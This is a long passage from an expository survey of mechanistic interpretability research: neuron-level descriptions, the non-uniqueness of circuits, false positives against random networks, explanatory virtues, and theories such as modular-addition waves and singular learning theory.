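They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest, but it may not be negligible. In the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise in loss was equivalent to training with 27% of the compute.

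Next they counted each neuron's functions. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the output, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

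Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. To check whether arbitrary mixtures of neurons would show the same pattern, Tigges and colleagues included random directions in activation space as a baseline. They conclude that neurons are the atomic units of the model's computation, although they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

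Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues evaluated in four ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification.** This tests whether the description can distinguish between a neuron's different modes.
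- **Simulation.** A model predicts the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers insert its predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- **Input synthesis.** A model uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

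Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests. If a neuron fired only on basketball scores, the description "sport" would be enough to tell those passages from random ones, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on football reports. Choi and colleagues had already found that users need descriptions precise enough to rule out such related passages. Simulation and input synthesis are harder tests, because an imprecise description gives wrong values on individual tokens and is a poor guide for writing text that activates the neuron.

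### Reactions and further tests

Some researchers praised Cammarata's essay as the most important AI paper of the year, but others were unconvinced, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Tigges and colleagues' measurements, published the following month, partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, since a good description of every neuron could still leave researchers unable to explain how the model plans or reasons.

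testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but returns to the original purpose of interpretability, which includes anticipating harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts firing on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Input synthesis does go beyond collected text, but only by looking for more of what the description already covers.

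Neurons in small models may be more likely to respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, examines three neurons in a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The third responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93 on an automated test, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. These three illustrative neurons don't show how common the problem is.

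inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, looking for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
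|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert intact, so their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when it is counted, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same loss.

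The number of neurons matters more than their share of the model in a search over combinations. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Those neurons form 41 billion pairs, about 400 times as many as in the smallest model.

### The cost of describing neurons and their combinations

Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 describing Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons, or 4.6 cents per neuron for both poles. Their human expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe one pole, so describing one pole of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours. The table shows what larger models and pairs of neurons would cost at 4.6 cents each. The last row is a hypothetical model with nearly all its weights in gated neurons of 21,000 weights each.

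| Model | Neurons | One description each | Pairs | One description per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | $21,000 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | $4.8 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.7 million | $309,000 | 2.25 × 10¹³ | $1 trillion |
| One trillion weights | 48 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About $50 trillion |

EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million autoencoder features for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, or less than a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, describing the 48 million neurons would cost about $42,000. Agents that run experiments on each neuron probably cost much more than Choi and colleagues' method. If they cost a dollar per neuron, the total would be $48 million.

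Describing every neuron in a network may be affordable for a large AI company, because the cost grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of possible combinations of neurons grows much faster. Descriptions can suggest which groups to test, for instance by showing that several neurons promote the same word, but they don't establish how the neurons work together. Two neurons with the same description could be backups for each other, or each could supply half of an answer.

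The simulation test has a similar limit because it measures the damage from ablating one neuron. If a researcher replaced all the neurons with simulations at once, the errors could add up, as they did in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons, or communities, without specifying their functions in advance. A community is necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction largely survives ablating all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, could replace all the MLP neurons in six layers, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 from the original prediction.

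The paper also cites a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that performs a step of addition. Once researchers know such a group, they can examine it thoroughly. One GPU could test all 268 million subsets of these 28 neurons on a single 100-token prompt in about 12 days. But the community search left many prompts unexplained, either because it missed the relevant groups or because the model uses too many neurons on those prompts.

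## Why a circuit that passes its tests may still not explain the model

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may be one of many that do, and others may imply different accounts of how the model works. A search can also find a convincing circuit in a network that has learned nothing. Both problems get worse as the number of candidate circuits grows, so a faster search doesn't remove them.

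### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could test almost every explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of its two inputs.

Circuit-first search finds a part of the network that gives the right output by itself, then works out what each of its neurons does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 made no errors. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations that fitted the activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

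Distributed alignment search uses an algorithm-first strategy. For this network, the algorithm might be "at least one input is 1, but not both", and a match passed only if patching always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations, partly because some combinations of a neuron's inputs never occur. Suppose one earlier neuron computes "not both" and another computes "neither" on the same two inputs. The second can never be 1 while the first is 0, so two gates that differ only on that combination fit the next neuron equally well. Researchers must also choose the activation level above which a neuron counts as 1, and different choices give different gates.

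Some of these explanations differ only in notation. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the matches, which cover four algorithms. Two of them, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but some differences are real. In that network, either of two neurons could be the one that stores "at least one input is 1".

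When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so these single-task networks may exaggerate the problem. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

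### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a language model if they start with a small group. Cammarata's essay describes a group of 18 in Qwen3-32B whose removal changed the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To say who killed the main character's father, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar groups in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. For each question of this kind, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by replacing their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

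In 28 of 32 cases, patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while patching 12 random ones never did. The whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data.

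*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. A model's components form so many subsets that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences in output don't change the prediction.

Two circuits with different connections may still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models that were copying a sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small transformers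 to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because comparing their connections is not enough to tell.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

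One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if every surviving explanation predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one, and different ways of dividing a network may suit different purposes.

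This supports having several explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. Two accounts that assign different steps to the same neuron can't both be right about it. Explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree on a new one, and a developer who disables one route to a harmful behaviour may leave another intact.

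Biologists have met this problem in a circuit that produces rhythms in crustaceans. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) recounts that Prinz and colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit in 2004. About 400,000 of them (2%) met all 15 criteria taken from recordings of real animals. The researchers ran each version under only one condition, so they couldn't tell which ones would still behave alike if disturbed.

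Another reply is to make the tests stricter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that preferring the smallest circuit is not enough. In its example, two interchangeable parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the pair, which is the only complete description, and gives no reason to choose A over B.

More interventions settle this case. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit containing both remains. As long as one candidate is exactly right, adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so researchers would have to search for those too. A formal certificate proves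 that one circuit is faithful but doesn't exclude others, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

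The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has not been trained to do anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which standard methods nevertheless produced plausible explanations of such networks:

- maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision still looked reasonable after researchers randomised the weights;
- probes recovered information about a sentence from random representations of it;
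- sparse autoencoders found features that seemed interpretable in untrained transformers;
- both circuit-first and algorithm-first searches found explanations of tiny random networks.

The paper also reports new tests of probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than chance, but none was significantly more accurate than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

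Unlike a dead fish, a random network still passes on information about the words in its input. A probe may therefore detect information that is really there, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model computed it. In a small Pythia model, a linear probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the vectors for their names, before any layer had run. After the vectors had passed through random layers, the probe explained 38%. It did clearly better than that on the trained model's final layers, so training had added something.

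The choice of comparison also matters in a trained model. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found that removing 12 neurons from a model with 0.6 billion weights reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%. The result held for new questions, and removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and showed no sign of storing facts about particular cities.

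The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions it must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They should report the uncertainty and, if several explanations fit, the whole set. They should also run the same method on alternatives that lack the supposed mechanism, such as networks with random weights, and calculate:

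p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper calls this a low bar. Beating random networks shows that training produced something relevant, but not which of several explanations is right.

### More candidates, more false finds

Suppose a researcher tests a million possible interactions and accepts any result that chance would produce no more than 1% of the time. If none of the interactions is real, about 10,000 will pass. If 1,000 are real and the test detects them all, about 11,000 will pass, and only about 9% of those will be real.

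The table applies this to Llama-3.1-8B, assuming that no effect is real. The last column gives the error rate each test would need to keep the chance of any false positive at 1%.

| Candidates | Number | Expected false finds at 1% | Error rate needed per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pairs of heads | 523,776 | 5,200 | 1 in 52 million |
| Pairs of neurons | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 1.05 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

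Researchers measure effects on a limited sample of prompts, so some findings are false positives that arise by chance. Retesting on a second independent sample of prompts would cut the 10,000 false positives to about 100, and a third would cut them to about one. Retesting doesn't rule out effects that are consistent across prompts but would also appear in a random network.

Testing a million candidates one by one against random networks would take about 100 million networks to reach the required error rate. It takes much less compute to run the complete search on each random network and compare its best result with the best result from the trained model. The search then has the same number of chances to produce a false find in every network, and 99 random networks are enough for a 1% test. But the search has to run 100 times, which is only practical if each run takes little compute.

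### What neuroscientists would make of a computer chip

Even a real and repeatable effect may reveal little about how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a fully understood chip from early home computers. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped one or two games.

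The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game fails if it uses the damaged part. A researcher who sees Donkey Kong fail might wrongly conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel shown, although none of them had a direct role in setting it.

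Engineers explain the chip in levels. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction, decodes it and applies it to stored numbers. The part that does the arithmetic is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Engineers hardly mention individual transistors when explaining the higher levels.

Jonas and Kording note that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if the chip had performed only one operation. Interpretability researchers come closer to this by using narrow tasks, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. But a component that matters in one task may have a more general function that the task doesn't reveal. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that are already understood before trusting them on others.

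### Judging a circuit by its explanatory virtues

The most accurate explanation of a network's output is a complete record of its computation, but that record is as complicated as the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore look to the philosophy of science for qualities besides accuracy that make an explanation more likely to be true. Researchers need such criteria to choose between rival explanations, such as the different algorithms proposed for how small networks do modular addition.

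An explanation is mechanistic only if it refers to real parts of the model, traces cause and effect step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues most important in such an explanation: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on observations made after the explanation) and being hard to vary.

An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits the underworld makes a testable prediction, but any other goddess would serve just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out so easily, and it also correctly predicts opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. In symbols, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score

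log P(observations | E) − complexity of E

Another virtue of an explanation is that it accounts for several observations together. Suppose two behaviours each appear in half of all models. If one mechanism produces both, the probability of finding both in the same model is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if their causes are unrelated. The gain from the shared explanation is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which here is one bit.

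The table applies these ideas to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task.

| Virtue | Evidence for the circuit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong: it recovers 87% of the logit difference |
| Simplicity | Moderate: the heads form a few groups with clear roles, but the circuit also relies on unexplained MLP layers |
| Fruitfulness | Mixed: removing the name movers had far less effect than expected, and the circuit fails on some ordinary inputs |
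| Hard to vary | Doubtful: smaller versions score almost as well |
| Explaining several things together | Weak: it was built to explain one sentence pattern |
| Following from general laws | Absent: no principle predicts that a language model will contain name movers |

These ratings are judgements, and the framework doesn't specify how to weigh one virtue against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own ratings of circuit research as a whole are similar, high for accuracy and low for fruitfulness, unification and general laws. They compare listing a model's features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

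### From a finding to a mechanism

Explanatory virtues help researchers choose between finished explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence before an explanation is finished. They propose five principles based on the history of neuroscience, and add that every conclusion depends on how researchers took their measurements. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, the ranking of the heads changes with the altered prompt researchers use.

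The choice of component in a circuit is a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists can tell what an animal is doing using only neurons that don't respond selectively to the task. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as components, but Bushnaq and colleagues found functions spread over several heads in another model, so heads may be the wrong unit.

**2. Does the model use the information?** Much of the human visual system carries information about what kind of object a person sees, but only part of the system predicts how the person will classify the object. There is good evidence that the model uses the information in the name circuit, because altering the circuit's heads changes the model's answer.

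Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disrupts other regions that normally don't need the silenced one. Similarly, when a name mover head is removed from GPT-2 small, the drop in performance depends on how the backup heads respond, so it doesn't measure the name mover's own contribution.

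**4. How the components depend on one another**

When scientists briefly silenced one side of a brain area that mice use to plan movements, that side's activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time, which suggests that each side can restore the other. Removing name movers and backups separately and then together gave the same kind of evidence about the name circuit. Researchers still don't know what produces the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

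The fifth step is to check what stays the same under other conditions, then reconsider the first choice. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features that cover much the same space of activations. For the name task, Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that found consistent circuits in Pythia models of different sizes, so the role of a name mover may be more stable than the position of any particular head.

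Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence each step requires. Finding the same role in ten models also wouldn't show that an eleventh must have it. To show that, researchers would need to know why training produces name movers.

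## Theories that predict what a network will learn

With a theory of why training produces a mechanism, researchers could predict the mechanism's form before looking inside a model. They could then test for that form directly, which takes far fewer experiments than searching through subsets of components. Nobody has derived name movers from such a theory. The best-developed theory of this kind concerns small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

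Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add numbers modulo 113. Its MLP layer has 512 neurons, so there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets of neurons. A researcher who knows that the network adds by using sine and cosine waves has only 56 candidate frequencies to check.

### How waves add numbers

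The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A circle's frequency, k, is how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around it. The number a then has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It combines the two inputs using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

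sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, it uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each possible answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights. The score for c is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

With k = 1, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that higher frequencies have sharper peaks but more of them. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

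Only 56 nonzero frequencies need checking, because frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine at every whole number, and the same sine with its sign reversed. Together with the constant given by frequency zero, the 56 cosine-sine pairs can reproduce any list of 113 numbers, so the set of candidates is complete. The substantive prediction is that the network will use only a few of these frequencies.

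### What inspection found in 2023

Nanda and colleagues started from the trained network and noticed that its weights and activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed. They took a Fourier transform of the weights, which measures the strength of each frequency, and found six strong frequencies in the part of the network that represents its inputs. Later parts of the network made significant use of five.

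Waves at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the fitted waves, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing the other frequencies slightly improved it.

The waves were also an early sign of a sudden change in ability. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it could not reliably add new pairs until it had gone through the data about 10,000 times. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's performance using only the key frequencies improved steadily before the jump. They divided training into memorisation, circuit formation, and cleanup, during which the memorised answers disappeared.

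### Deriving the waves from the training data

The 2023 study showed that the network uses waves, but it did not explain why training produces them. Theorists then worked on explaining this, at first under simplified conditions. For instance, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) relied on a non-standard penalty on the weights.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a two-layer network under more ordinary training. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on their random initial strengths and on how well the neuron's input and output waves line up. The theory therefore predicts that each neuron will settle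 on one frequency, but predicting which one requires knowing the initial weights.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves without assuming them. It starts from a table of the training data. The right answer is always the second number shifted by an amount that is different for each first number. If the first number is 5, for example, the shift is 5. These shifts appear in the calculation of how the weights change early in training.

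A pattern keeps its shape under every shift if each step along it multiplies its value by the same number, ω. The pattern repeats after 113 steps, so ω¹¹³ must equal 1. Only the constant pattern and the waves satisfy this. Each frequency therefore develops almost independently while the weights are small.

For one neuron and one frequency, let u and v be the strengths of the wave in the weights that read the two inputs, and z its strength in the weights that write the answer. Once the waves line up, u changes at the rate

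du/dt = C v z − λu

C is a positive constant, and λ is the weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks all weights during training. The equations for v and z have the same form. If all three strengths equal s, the wave grows only if s is greater than λ/C.

Growth also speeds up as a wave gets stronger, which is why one frequency comes to dominate. With C = 1 and no weight decay, a wave that starts at a strength of 0.2 would become infinitely strong after 5 units of time. A wave that starts at 0.1 would only have reached 0.2 by then. The approximation fails before any wave becomes infinitely strong, but by the time it fails, one frequency is already much stronger than the others.

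In experiments with 10% of the training labels randomised, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew each had a dominant frequency. With no weight decay, the network memorised the training data, including the wrong labels, and failed on new pairs. Moderate weight decay let it generalise, and too much prevented it from learning.

The waves in modular addition were already known, so deriving them three years later is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Wang, Yao and colleagues also applied their method to XOR and observed the frequency it predicted. The derivation requires small initial weights, two layers and a task with an exact, known symmetry.

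That symmetry also determines where to look for a pattern. Earlier researchers had found many frequencies in the weights of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime, and had concluded that the networks use a less interpretable method for this task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 17 modulo 113. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, the network's representation again consisted of a few waves.

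### The clock and the pizza

Networks can use the same waves in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two methods. The clock method, described above, multiplies cosines and sines of the two inputs. The pizza method averages the two points on the circle, then finds which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

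The midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, or directly opposite. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gives the two methods different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, while three gave 91.4%.

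The formulas predict a difference that researchers can measure without searching for a circuit. The right answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs in the pizza method but not in the clock method. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Networks tended to use the pizza method when their attention was fixed and the clock method when they could learn where to attend. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the clock method.

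Two later studies dispute that these are different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network use equivalent representations and the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) fits both to an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. The networks can still produce different logits, because two networks can share an abstract algorithm but carry out its steps differently. A theory therefore has to specify the level of detail it predicts.

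Many networks didn't form clean circles, which is a larger problem for the theory. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers formed them, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The test for circles was strict, so networks that mixed several waves may also have failed it.

A derived mechanism also does not fully explain a network. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 weights failed.

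### Belief states from a known source

Another line of work uses the process that generated a network's training data to predict what the network will represent. Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It prints "x" 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B, and after each symbol it stays in the same state 90% of the time. An observer who starts out considering both states equally likely should assign A a probability of 80% after seeing one "x". Because the source may switch states before the next symbol, this probability then falls to 74%. A second "x" raises it to 92%.

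These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain everything in the past text that helps predict future text. A network that predicts as well as possible therefore has to keep track of them in some form. The theory also predicts that a linear map can recover them from the residual stream.

When a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the possible points form a fractal. A researcher can calculate this shape before training begins. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sources and recovered the predicted fractal from the residual stream with a linear map.

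*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a more realistic test. The researchers generated text while steering a language model along sparse autoencoder features, so that the text contained a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. They trained a second model on this text, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal observer's beliefs on 4,000 documents and tested the map on 1,000 others. The beliefs decoded from the model were a noisier version of the ideal observer's.

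Guessing the current state correctly is weak evidence for the theory, because both of the study's control models could do it to some extent. One guessed better than chance, since the steering features also occur in ordinary text, but it did not track the full beliefs. The other had seen the eight states just as often and could identify the active one after enough text. The theory's distinctive prediction is about the probabilities of the states while the active one is still uncertain.

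These experiments work because the researchers know the source. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary writing, so the theory can't yet specify the full set of beliefs in a commercial language model. The theory predicts what the network represents, but not which heads or neurons compute it.

### Shapes that follow from correlations

Researchers can measure correlations in ordinary text without knowing the process that produced it. These correlations may explain why language models arrange some concepts in simple shapes, such as the months of the year in a circle.

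The four seasons illustrate the argument. Suppose the strength of association between two seasons in text is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These values depend only on the distance between the seasons, so shifting every season by one leaves the table of associations unchanged. As in modular addition, the basic patterns in such a table are waves. Apart from the constant pattern, the strongest are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. A model that keeps only those two dimensions places the seasons at the corners of a square, in the right order. With twelve months and associations that weaken smoothly with distance, the same calculation places the months around a circle.

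In 2026, Karkada and colleagues derived such shapes for word-embedding models, which represent each word as one vector based on the words that occur near it. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They also checked their predictions in large language models.

The circles also exist in models with billions of weights, much larger than those in the modular addition studies. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Altering these representations changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, which require addition modulo 7. This links the predicted shape to a computation the models perform. The correlations explain the circle, but they don't determine how later layers use it.

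### Singular learning theory and stages in training

Singular learning theory tries to predict when a network will change from one kind of solution to another. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics that is broad enough to cover deep neural networks. A Bayesian learner considers all possible settings of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. The theory scores each region of possible weights roughly as follows, where a lower score means more probability:

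score = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is now the region's learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. If many weight settings near the best one work almost as well, λ is small. For a single weight x, a loss of x² gives λ = 1/2, while the flatter x⁴ gives 1/4.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 5,092 and the complex one 5,821, so the learner selects the simple one, because lower scores are better. With a million examples, the complex solution scores about 8,800 lower than the simple one, so the learner selects it instead. The switch occurs at about 104,000 examples. A sequence of such switches would produce stages in learning.

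The theory considers all possible weights, whereas real training follows a single path through them, so applying the theory to training requires an extra assumption. Researchers test this assumption by estimating λ at different points in training. Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to help divide the training of a two-layer language model with about three million weights into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases. Later it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

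This prediction is less specific than the one about waves in modular addition. Researchers can use a change in λ to decide when to look for a new mechanism, but they still have to identify it. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, argues that real networks' finite size and many dimensions limit the theory's practical use. It treats the experiments as valuable but not as validation of the theory itself.

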